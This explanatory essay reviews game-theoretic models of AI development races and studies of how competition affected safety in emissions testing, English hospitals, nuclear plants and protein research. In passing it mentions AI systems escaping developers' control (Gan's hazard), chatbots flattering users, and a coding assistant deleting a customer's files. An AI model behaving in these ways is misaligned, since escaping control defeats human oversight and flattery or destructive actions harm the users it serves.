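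*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team starts with a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

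If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, so it has no reason to give up any safety. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so a team will take almost any risk to win.

As in the two-firm game, the teams gain nothing as a group by cutting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that each team has the same chance of winning when averaged over their capabilities. With three teams and an enmity of 0.5, each team's expected payoff is two-thirds of the expected safety level. If that level falls from 90% to 60%, every team's expected payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

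Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team overtake it. If the leader's safety level is *s* and the enmity between teams is *e*, the second team can expect a payoff of (1 − *e*) × *s* if it loses, so it won't cut its own safety below that value to win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

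Extra teams increase the danger because they tend to shrink the leading team's advantage. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is one-third with two teams but only one-sixth with five. The effect is strongest when taking risks matters more than skill, because the gaps between teams are then small compared with what each could gain by cutting safety.

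*Racing to the precipice* also finds that information about capabilities raises the danger. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result, but a leader that sees a rival close behind knows how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. EA Forum's *AI race* warns that this finding could do harm if teams took it as a reason for secrecy, since secrecy would make it harder for rivals to trust each other.

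The finding about information depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is being careful has no later chance to reward that care, so it can use the knowledge only to compete better.

### How much faster do rivals go?

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of racing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI systems can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%, and each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research for the whole period.

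A larger research share brings the end of the period closer, but not in proportion. Gan's formula for the arrival time *T*, in months, at a research share *x* is:

e^(γ*T*) = 1 + (*x*₀ / *x*)^ε × (e^(γ*T*₀) − 1)

Here *x*₀ is the research share at full speed, 50%, and *T*₀ is the time the period takes at full speed, 18 months. The exponent ε is one-half, so a lab needs four times as much computing power to double its pace. The growth rate of research capacity is γ. Capacity doubles every 12 months, so e^(γ*T*) equals 2^(*T*/12).

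A lab that halves its research share, from 50% to 25%, arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. At full speed, 2^(18/12) is about 2.83, so the last bracket is 1.83. Halving the share multiplies this by the square root of 2, which gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. Research capacity takes 22.1 months to grow 3.59-fold. The delay is only about four months, partly because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

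Delay reduces risk in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Each extra month of research makes every later stage less dangerous, although the lab also spends longer at each stage. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong the danger, and they would not slow down even if they acted together.

A lab deciding alone gives too little weight to this benefit, for two reasons. The first is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total. The second is that the labs are competing for commercial leadership, which an earlier lab is more likely to win. In the baseline case, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of both rivals would have a 55% chance of winning, compared with one-third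 if all three were level.

These motives determine how much a month's delay must improve safety before a lab will accept it. Gan measures this improvement as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. Racing labs wait another month only if doing so cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Of this, 0.075 comes from the contest, 0.005 from the hazard externality and 0.0025 from the ordinary preference for earning money sooner. Under a common rule that gave every lab the same research share, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough, because delaying all the labs equally would not change any lab's chance of winning.

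| Case in Gan's model | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The model produces the 69-month figure, but the 18 months are an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore estimates how much longer labs would take under a common rule if racing took 18 months and carried a 75% risk, but it cannot show that competition makes them finish in 18 months. The common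 rule maximizes the labs' joint profits and ignores customers who would have to wait years for better models, as well as people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would hurt.

One lab acting alone would reduce the risk much less than the rule would. If it cut its research share to 0.06%, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring. Those 18 percentage points would still be a large reduction for one company to achieve. But by Gan's formula, the rivals would arrive after about 20 months and the restrained lab after 69, so the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one-third to about 1%.

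When a lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. With three labs, Gan finds that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. The baseline prize is exactly three times that amount, so rivals do not react to a small slowdown and slow down only in response to a big one.

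If every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even without adopting it. No lab could gain a lead by speeding up. Each lab's research would also move every other lab forward, so a lab that sped up would bring all the added danger on itself. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The hazard in Gan's calculation covers only AI systems that escape their developers' control, so it leaves out criminals who might use the published findings.

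More spending on safety helps less than one might hope. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs put all their remaining computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. For the same reason, the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits with no limit on speed, would not slow the race in this model.

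Gan also tested how much the results depend on the inputs. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and the pattern stays the same. If it lasts less than about 13 months, labs never choose a 50% research share, however strong or weak the contest is. At the contest's original strength, labs race as fast as they can when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months.

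The role of the contest is less certain. Gan measures it as a share of the gap between the risk under racing and the risk under a common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the two figures fall to 69% and 20%. Below a risk of about 12%, the wish for early profits and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past a 50% research share even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these do not assume development at full speed. Someone who accepts these estimates therefore has less reason to blame the race for commercial leadership and more reason to blame each lab's disregard for its rivals' losses.

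### When firms can watch each other

Gan's labs choose a research share once and cannot change it, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and each sees what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm goes beyond what this knowledge can make safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

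Whether pacing can last depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cut-offs. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If the risk is constant once a firm has passed the limit, the lower cut-off is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)α. For example, if α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the cut-offs are a 5% and a 10% risk of disaster per year.

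Below 5%, two firms that race together earn more on average than two that pace together, even after allowing for disaster, so they have no shared wish to stop and either would abandon an agreement to pace. Between 5% and 10%, both would be better off pacing, and they can keep doing so if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. But both may also keep racing, because a firm that slows down while its rival races on gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. Above 10%, it no longer makes sense for both firms always to race, since a leader does better by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

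This result is more encouraging than the two-firm game, where both companies skipped the safety work even though both would have gained if both had done it. Firms that meet repeatedly can punish each other, so restraint can survive without a regulator. However, the result covers only risks that are bad for the firms' own profits. In the example, a 4% yearly chance of disaster falls in the range where firms race, though the public might find it intolerable. Faster safety research would help. If safety advanced at three-quarters of top speed, the cut-offs would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and the firms could sustain pacing at a 4% risk.

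Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a firm can speed up before its rival finds out. If the rival takes six months to find out and safety advances at half of top speed, the firm that breaks away gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which the rival cannot close by racing afterwards. When the risk is moderate, pacing breaks down if detection takes longer than a certain time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the AI testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

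In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop even if it expected its rival to advance no further. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, both may continue forever, which makes disaster certain. Each firm may also be unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. When firms have very little trust that their rival is rational, the race always ends in disaster, while at moderate levels of trust they may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. At these moderate levels, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

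These findings on transparency seem to contradict those of Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safest, but the two differ in when firms learn about their rivals and how they can respond. If a firm learns how strong its rival is and then makes one final choice, the knowledge helps it race. If it can keep checking whether the rival has slowed and adjust its own speed, the knowledge makes a promise to slow down if the rival does more useful. AI companies are closer to the second situation because they release models every few months and can change course between releases, but they can't see much of each other's work.

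Some evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round. They chose it less often when the risk to themselves was highest. Players in a laboratory game may behave differently from a board, which can consult engineers and take weeks to decide.

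### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

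They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI would bring a loss on average. Dziuda explains that they do so "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose there are three firms. A safe win is worth 80 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 100, and the winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing one. Winning is worth −10 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build the AI. But a firm that drops out still faces a 50% chance of a disaster caused by one of the other two, which is an expected loss of 50. Staying in gives it a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth about 13 on average and reduces its expected loss to about 37. All three firms therefore race, although each would prefer that nobody did.

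This may explain why some company heads warn about AI while building it. They could sincerely think the race is bad and still be right, by their own estimates, to stay in it. They also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, because limits on the whole industry would relieve each firm of the pressure to cut safety. The case for staying is weaker for a firm whose presence makes its rivals hurry. If dropping out lowered the chance of disaster from 50% to 35%, the firm in the example would expect to lose 35 by leaving and 37 by staying.

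In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to more safety and less speed leads its rivals to slow down too, which may leave them all better off. Gan's results are less favourable to a firm that slows down alone, mainly because its rivals slow down much less. The two models also differ on resources. In the first, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm then has enough to work on both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms.

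An earlier paper by one of the same economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful and more dangerous, and the least careful player determines the risk for everyone. A player that is stricter than its rivals therefore loses strength without making anyone safer. All players end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the player who most wants to win.

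Two rivals are the worst case in this model if the players value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe. A small increase in power shifts much more of the prize when there are two players than when there are ten. If power is decisive enough, though, every player drops its restrictions completely, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

Polborn's example is the American atomic bomb project, where in 1942 some physicists feared that an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to lose the war to the Nazis than take any such chance. He later accepted a limit of about three in a million, and the project went ahead when calculations came out slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real danger was that the physicists had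 the wrong model. The two-firm game has the same weakness, since no board knows the value of *h*, and a company that sincerely puts it at 5% will go ahead while a more worried rival holds back.

These models differ on how the number of firms affects risk, partly because they treat an extra firm differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed stock of resources among more firms, while Gan gives each new lab its own chips. In his main case, Gan also keeps the industry's total hazard the same at any given research share, however many labs there are. If each lab instead brings its own hazard, competitive pressure peaks at three labs, although total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. In all the models, two competitors are more dangerous than one firm alone, but the effect of a fourth or fifth is much less certain.

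### What the results depend on

Firms in these models pass the limit mainly because the prize for being first is large. If releasing first earned 55 in the two-firm game instead of 80, and left 45 for the careful company, skipping the safety work would be worthwhile only when *h* was below about 9%. At 10%, both companies would do the work without any rule. In Gan's model, if a head start counted for half as much, racing labs would cut their research share from 50% to 8%. Nobody has measured how much a head start in AI is worth, and it may be modest if customers can easily switch to a better model a few months later.

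A firm may also gain by releasing second, because it can learn from its rival's experience. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back for too long for this reason. They also find that an advantage for the first firm to release can lead to premature releases, especially when rivals' technologies are similar.

Shared harm matters less in the two-firm game than in Gan's model. In the two-firm game, even if an accident destroyed only the company that caused it and left the whole market to the survivor, a firm would still do better by skipping the work at any *h* below 37.5%, whether its rival was careful or careless. In Gan's model, if each lab took into account all the danger its research created for the industry, racing labs would cut their research share to 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%.

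Firms may suffer no harm from passing a beneficial limit. If a product slowly makes its users worse off but never causes an accident, *h* is zero. Releasing early still pays, and when both companies do it they earn 50 each, the same as if both had waited, while their users lose. Threats between rivals cannot protect this kind of limit, because the firms have nothing to gain by keeping to it.

The models also assume that safety work takes extra time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that a developer spends on safety instead of speed. The careful company in the game loses sales only because its safety work delays the release. But in some models, competition makes products safer because customers notice safety and pay for it.

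Finally, nobody in the two-firm game can impose a rule on both companies. At an *h* of 10%, a company gains 22 by skipping the work, whether its rival is careful (72 against 50) or careless (40 against 18). A penalty of more than 22 for skipping it, payable on release, would therefore make each company do the work regardless of what it expected the other to do. If a regulator caught only half of the companies that skipped it, the penalty would have to be more than 44.

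## When does competition make products safer, and what happened in other industries?

In the two-firm game, nobody pays extra for a safer product, but in many markets a firm that neglects safety loses sales. Carmakers advertise their crash-test results, and a restaurant that makes its diners ill soon loses them to competitors.

### What buyers will pay for

Suppose a manufacturer can spend $30 a unit to remove a defect that does $100 of harm on average. A buyer who knows about the defect and would suffer the harm should be willing to pay up to $100 more for a unit without it. The manufacturer can therefore remove the defect, charge $50 more, earn an extra $20 a unit and still take customers from rivals that leave it in.

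If buyers cannot tell the two versions apart, none will pay the extra $50, and a firm that saves the $30 can undercut one that spends it. If the harm falls on a neighbour, even a well-informed buyer has no selfish reason to pay more.

Liability can make up for this. If victims always recover their losses, leaving the defect in costs the firm $100 a unit, so it will spend the $30 to fix it. But if only one victim in five can prove what caused the injury, the firm expects to pay $20 a unit and does better by leaving the defect in.

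The effect of competition on safety also depends on how firms compete. When buyers compare little besides price, a firm can spend less on safety measures they can't see and use the savings to lower its price. When a government fixes the price, firms have to attract customers in other ways, and they may make the product safer if customers want safety.

The airlines that bought the 737 MAX had good reason to want a safe plane, but they could not judge the risk from its MCAS flight-control system while Boeing kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Dario Amodei hopes that safer AI companies will attract better staff and that rivals will then copy them. That also requires staff to be able to tell which companies are safer.

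### Safety spending in an AI supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies this reasoning to everyday AI errors, such as bad advice or offensive replies. In the model, one provider supplies a language model to several firms that compete for the same customers. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot does this loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

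The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each firm then bargains with it separately over an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally chooses how much to sell. More training data means fewer accidents, but each extra batch helps less than the one before. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

*c* = *a* + *b* / *N*^β

Here *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's product, *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much accidents cost the firm, and β measures how quickly data reduces them. If the provider has not already supplied enough data, the firm adds its own until *N* reaches:

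*N* = (β × *b* × *A* / λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the cost of one training example, and *A* is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises slightly. If accidents cost the firm nothing, *b* is zero and the firm buys no safety data, however strong the competition. If β is 1, doubling *b* through higher fines increases the amount of data the firm buys by 41%.

Competition changes *A* in two opposite ways. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and help it take sales from its rivals, especially if their products are similar. But competition also leaves each firm with fewer sales and less profit, so the firm has less to gain from making its product safer.

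With β at 1, Tsoy's formulas give the amounts of safety data below, scaled so that 100 is the amount behind each product when two firms compete. Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

| Market | What firms choose | Best for industry profit | Best for "market welfare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, similarity 0.5 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| Five firms, similarity 0.5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
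| Five firms, similarity 0.9 | 80 | 39 | 70 |

Competing firms always choose more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because some of the sales a firm gains by being safer come from its rivals, and the industry as a whole gains nothing from that shift. Yet each firm chooses less safety when there are five firms than when there are two, because each sells less.

Market welfare is the industry's profit plus customers' benefit from buying the products. When five firms sell very similar products, they choose more safety than the level that maximizes market welfare, which never happens with only two firms. But market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. Counting that harm would raise the best level, so the firms choosing 80 when the best level is 70 are not necessarily too careful from their users' point of view.

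The provider has a weaker reason to invest because it gains from a safer model only by charging higher fees, and it has to share that gain with the firms. The firms might be better off if they all paid it to do more, but each one bargains alone. Suppose 100 of the provider's training examples are worth ten of a firm's own because they are less relevant to its business. If the firms pay by subscription and have the same bargaining power as the provider, it may collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. When the firms make up the shortfall themselves, their products are just as safe but at a higher cost. When they rely entirely on the provider, the products are less safe.

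Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training neither delays a product nor makes it less useful. It therefore describes the travel agencies much better than it describes a board whose AI system might help someone build a biological weapon.

### When rivals would rather cooperate

Even when buyers don't reward safety, firms may still cooperate to keep to a safety standard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, identifies five factors that make this more likely. The first is high trust, meaning each company expects the others to act responsibly. Cooperation is also easier if companies gain a lot when all of them are responsible (shared upside) and lose a lot when none of them is (shared downside). It also helps if a company loses little by being the only responsible one (low exposure)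 and gains little by being the only one to cut corners (low advantage).

In the two-firm game with a 10% accident risk, trust cannot help, because a firm that is certain its rival will do the safety work still gets 72 by skipping its own and only 50 by doing it.

Suppose staff would leave a company that cut corners while its rival did the work, reducing that company's payoff from 72 to 45. A company that is sure its rival will do the work would then do better by doing it too. But it has to be more than 81% sure, because if it is wrong, it gets only 18 instead of the 40 it would get by also skipping the work. If a government contract raised the lone careful company's payoff from 18 to 35, it would need to be only 50% sure. Without the contract, 29% would be enough if the companies expected just 20 each when both skipped the work.

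Companies act on what they believe these payoffs are, so *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* recommends correcting mistaken beliefs. Its examples are the belief that safety risks can be ignored, too much concern with beating rivals rather than with doing well, and the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. It also says that avoiding misunderstandings may matter most between countries with different languages and cultures. This advice is useful if companies overestimate what they would gain from cutting corners. But if a company really would get 72 by being the only one to cut corners, correcting its beliefs will not remove the incentive to do so.

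### Fixed prices and what customers want

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. It also fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. Most car owners want their cars to pass, and a garage that passes them is more likely to keep the owners' repair business, which for one model of Jeep is worth over $2,200 a year. The people who breathe the exhaust have no influence over which garage the owner chooses.

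In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. 93% of cars passed. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, or about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. Garages had 1.6 close competitors on average, so this amounts to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

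Several details suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and these did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also made little difference to the results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Each competitor had at least three times as much effect on garages that had opened within the past year and had few regular customers as on established ones.

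A slightly stricter test seems to have removed most of the effect of competition on pass rates, even though the garages had as many rivals as before. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after a good deal of driving. The test let cars built from 1996 to 2000 pass with two indicators not ready, but allowed later models only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

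Bennett and colleagues do not treat their result as proof of cause and effect, because garages are not located at random. The effect is also small compared with total cheating. Earlier studies of an older type of test estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. But the result probably understates the effect of competition, because drivers can travel much further than two blocks, so even a garage with no close neighbour has some competitors, and the first close competitor has about three times the average effect. The false passes did a lot of damage because the dirtiest 5% of cars produce half of all car emissions. Bennett and colleagues estimate that these passes added as much pollution as another million cars.

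English hospitals have competed both with and without fixed prices. In the 1990s, hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) could set their own prices and competed for annual contracts to treat patients. The organisations paying for treatment could easily compare prices and waiting times but knew much less about the quality of care.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times but higher death rates among heart attack patients, which was their measure of quality. To measure competition, they counted how many other hospitals lay within 30 minutes' drive of each one. They followed the hospitals from 1991 to 1999. Ministers introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. These changes helped them separate the effect of competition from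 other differences between city and country hospitals. They concluded that hospitals facing more competition had neglected aspects of quality that buyers could not see in order to shorten waiting times, which buyers could see.

The government tried again in 2006, this time setting prices centrally and letting patients choose their hospital. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared how outcomes changed after the reform at hospitals with many potential competitors and at hospitals with few. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

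Fixing prices may not be what turned harmful competition into helpful competition, because in the 2000s the NHS also had much more money and patients had more information. Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so competition can lower their death rate only if hospitals improve their care in general to attract other patients. Bevan and Skellern, who reviewed the research on NHS competition in the medical journal *BMJ*, questioned whether that research supported government plans to extend the hospital market.

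The New York tests also show that fixed prices alone do not ensure that competition makes products safer. In both New York and England after 2006, fixed prices made sellers compete on what their customers valued. Hospital patients wanted to get better, so competition could improve their care. Car owners wanted a certificate, so competing sellers gave them one whether or not their cars were clean.

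### When a fault costs the owner money

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which sold the power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. She looked at unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. The sold reactors improved on all of these measures, although her estimates are imprecise because such events are uncommon. The new owners also generated over 40 billion kilowatt-hours more electricity a year from their reactors, which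 one might expect to cause more accidents.

Hausman thinks the same motive explains both improvements. Nuclear plants are cheap to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices makes a large profit every day the plant runs. If a plant earns a profit of $700,000 a day (an invented figure), a fault that closes it for a month costs the owner $21 million before repairs. A utility has less to lose if its regulator lets it recover its costs from customers.

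Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that competition made the plants safer is therefore weak, but neither study found that it made them less safe.

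Neither study can show what happened to the risk of a meltdown. If each reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, fifty reactors running for ten years would have about a 5% chance of at least one. If the sales had doubled the risk, that chance would have been about 10%, and there would most likely still have been no accident to reveal the change. Hausman assumes that a plant with fewer small faults is also less likely to have a disaster. This is reasonable where the same maintenance prevents both, but an owner might concentrate on the faults that most often interrupt production.

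She also stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Limited liability caps owners' losses in a meltdown, so they have too little to lose to be as careful as the public would want. Their incentive to be careful is even weaker at a plant about to close, because they have few future profits to protect. An AI company running out of money may have a similarly weak incentive.

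### Racing to publish first

Competition among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is closer to the technology races in economic models. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends another month checking its work may lose that credit to a rival.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied these races in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Its standard quality measures allowed them to compare hurried and careful work. They used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. Teams working on more promising proteins faced more competition, finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

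To test whether promising proteins are just harder to study, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists in large research consortia, whose careers depended less on publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor-quality work was weaker in this group, which suggests that the race to publish caused much of it.

Anyone can look up the quality measures in the archive, so hidden defects do not explain the result. The structural biologists rushed because they gained more from being first than from being thorough. Publishing test results for AI models may therefore do little for safety if customers and investors still give most of their money to whoever releases first. In structural biology, another team can redo a poor structure, which limits the damage, but a company that releases a dangerous model may not be able to undo the harm.

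### Does competition make people behave worse?

In the industry studies, sellers responded to what competition rewarded. Competition might also weaken people's moral restraint directly, which some economists have tested in experiments.

The best-known experiment is *Morals and Markets* (2013) by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, who asked people in Germany to choose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. When people decided alone, about 46% accepted 10 euros and let the mouse die. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, which they received only if they agreed to a deal that killed the mouse. About 72% of sellers would accept 10 euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, about 76% of sellers would.

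Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested the question much more broadly in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to propose experiments, randomly picked 45 of the 95 designs and assigned 18,123 online participants among them. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would raise the share of people willing to let the mouse die from 46% when deciding alone to about 50%, far below the 72% that Falk and Szech found.

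The results of the 45 experiments also varied much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues conclude that we can learn little about competition in general from any single design. Falk and Szech may have measured a real effect that depended on their particular market. Their bargaining version changed more than the amount of competition, since two people shared responsibility for the mouse's death and each might have felt less guilty.

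These experiments give little reason to think that competition by itself makes directors much less ethical. They are weaker evidence of what directors do when their company could lose its market by being cautious, because the participants had only small sums at stake. The industry studies are better evidence of that, and they suggest that the outcome depends mainly on which behaviour brings in money.

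### Rare, delayed and outside harms

| Market | Who suffers from poor safety or quality | What brings in business or credit | Effect of competition on safety or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | People who breathe the exhaust | A pass | Worse |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Patients | Low prices and short waits | Worse |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Attracting patients at a fixed price | Better |
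| US nuclear plants | The owner for small faults, the public in a meltdown | Running without interruption | No worse for small faults, unknown for meltdowns |
| Structural biology | Scientists who use the results | Publishing first | Worse |

Poor safety could cost the hospitals after 2006 and the nuclear plants money fairly quickly, because patients went elsewhere or the reactor stopped. In the other three cases, an organisation could gain by lowering quality. Neither the number of competitors nor a fixed price distinguishes the good cases from the bad.

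Competition should therefore help with AI errors that users notice and that harm those users directly. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to a competing product the same day. Tsoy's model covers errors of this kind, and a company that reduces them can expect to earn more.

Delayed harm gives users much less reason to switch. Someone whose judgement slowly gets worse over five years of relying on a chatbot may never connect the two. Competition could make the problem worse if people prefer the product that harms them. Users enjoy a chatbot that flatters them, much as customers like a lenient garage, and a company that makes its chatbot more critical may lose users to a rival. A beneficial limit is therefore hard to protect through consumer choice, even when consumers are the ones harmed.

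The New York garages are the closest comparison for harm to outsiders. A person who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, just as the owner of a polluting car looks for a lenient garage. Such customers are too few to matter to an AI company's revenue, but strict safeguards also block some harmless requests, and the people making those requests may leave too. New companies may be the most tempted to relax their safeguards, since they have few loyal customers and need to take some from established firms.

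Rare disasters pose a further problem, because a company can neglect safety for years without losing a customer. The nuclear industry dealt with part of this problem by making small failures expensive. Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would destroy it. Its owners expect to lose $50 million a year from that risk, no matter how much the disaster would harm the public. Now suppose the company would have a serious near miss every ten years, and a regulator suspends its product for 60 days after each one. If the company earns a profit of $20 million a day, each suspension costs it $1.2 billion, or $120 million a year on average. The owners then have more than twice as much financial reason to prevent near misses as they had to prevent the disaster. The suspensions would make a disaster less likely only if near misses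 and disasters have the same causes, and if the regulator learns of near misses the company would rather hide.

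## Does competition push human enhancement past safe or beneficial limits?

A drug that raises an anaemic patient's red blood cell count to normal is a treatment, but the same drug is an enhancement when a healthy cyclist takes it to win a race. Unlike the customers of most risky technologies, people who use enhancements often compete with each other, just as the makers do. A student who takes a memory drug before an entrance exam may get a place that would have gone to another candidate, which gives next year's candidates a reason to take it too.

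### Positional goods and the doping game

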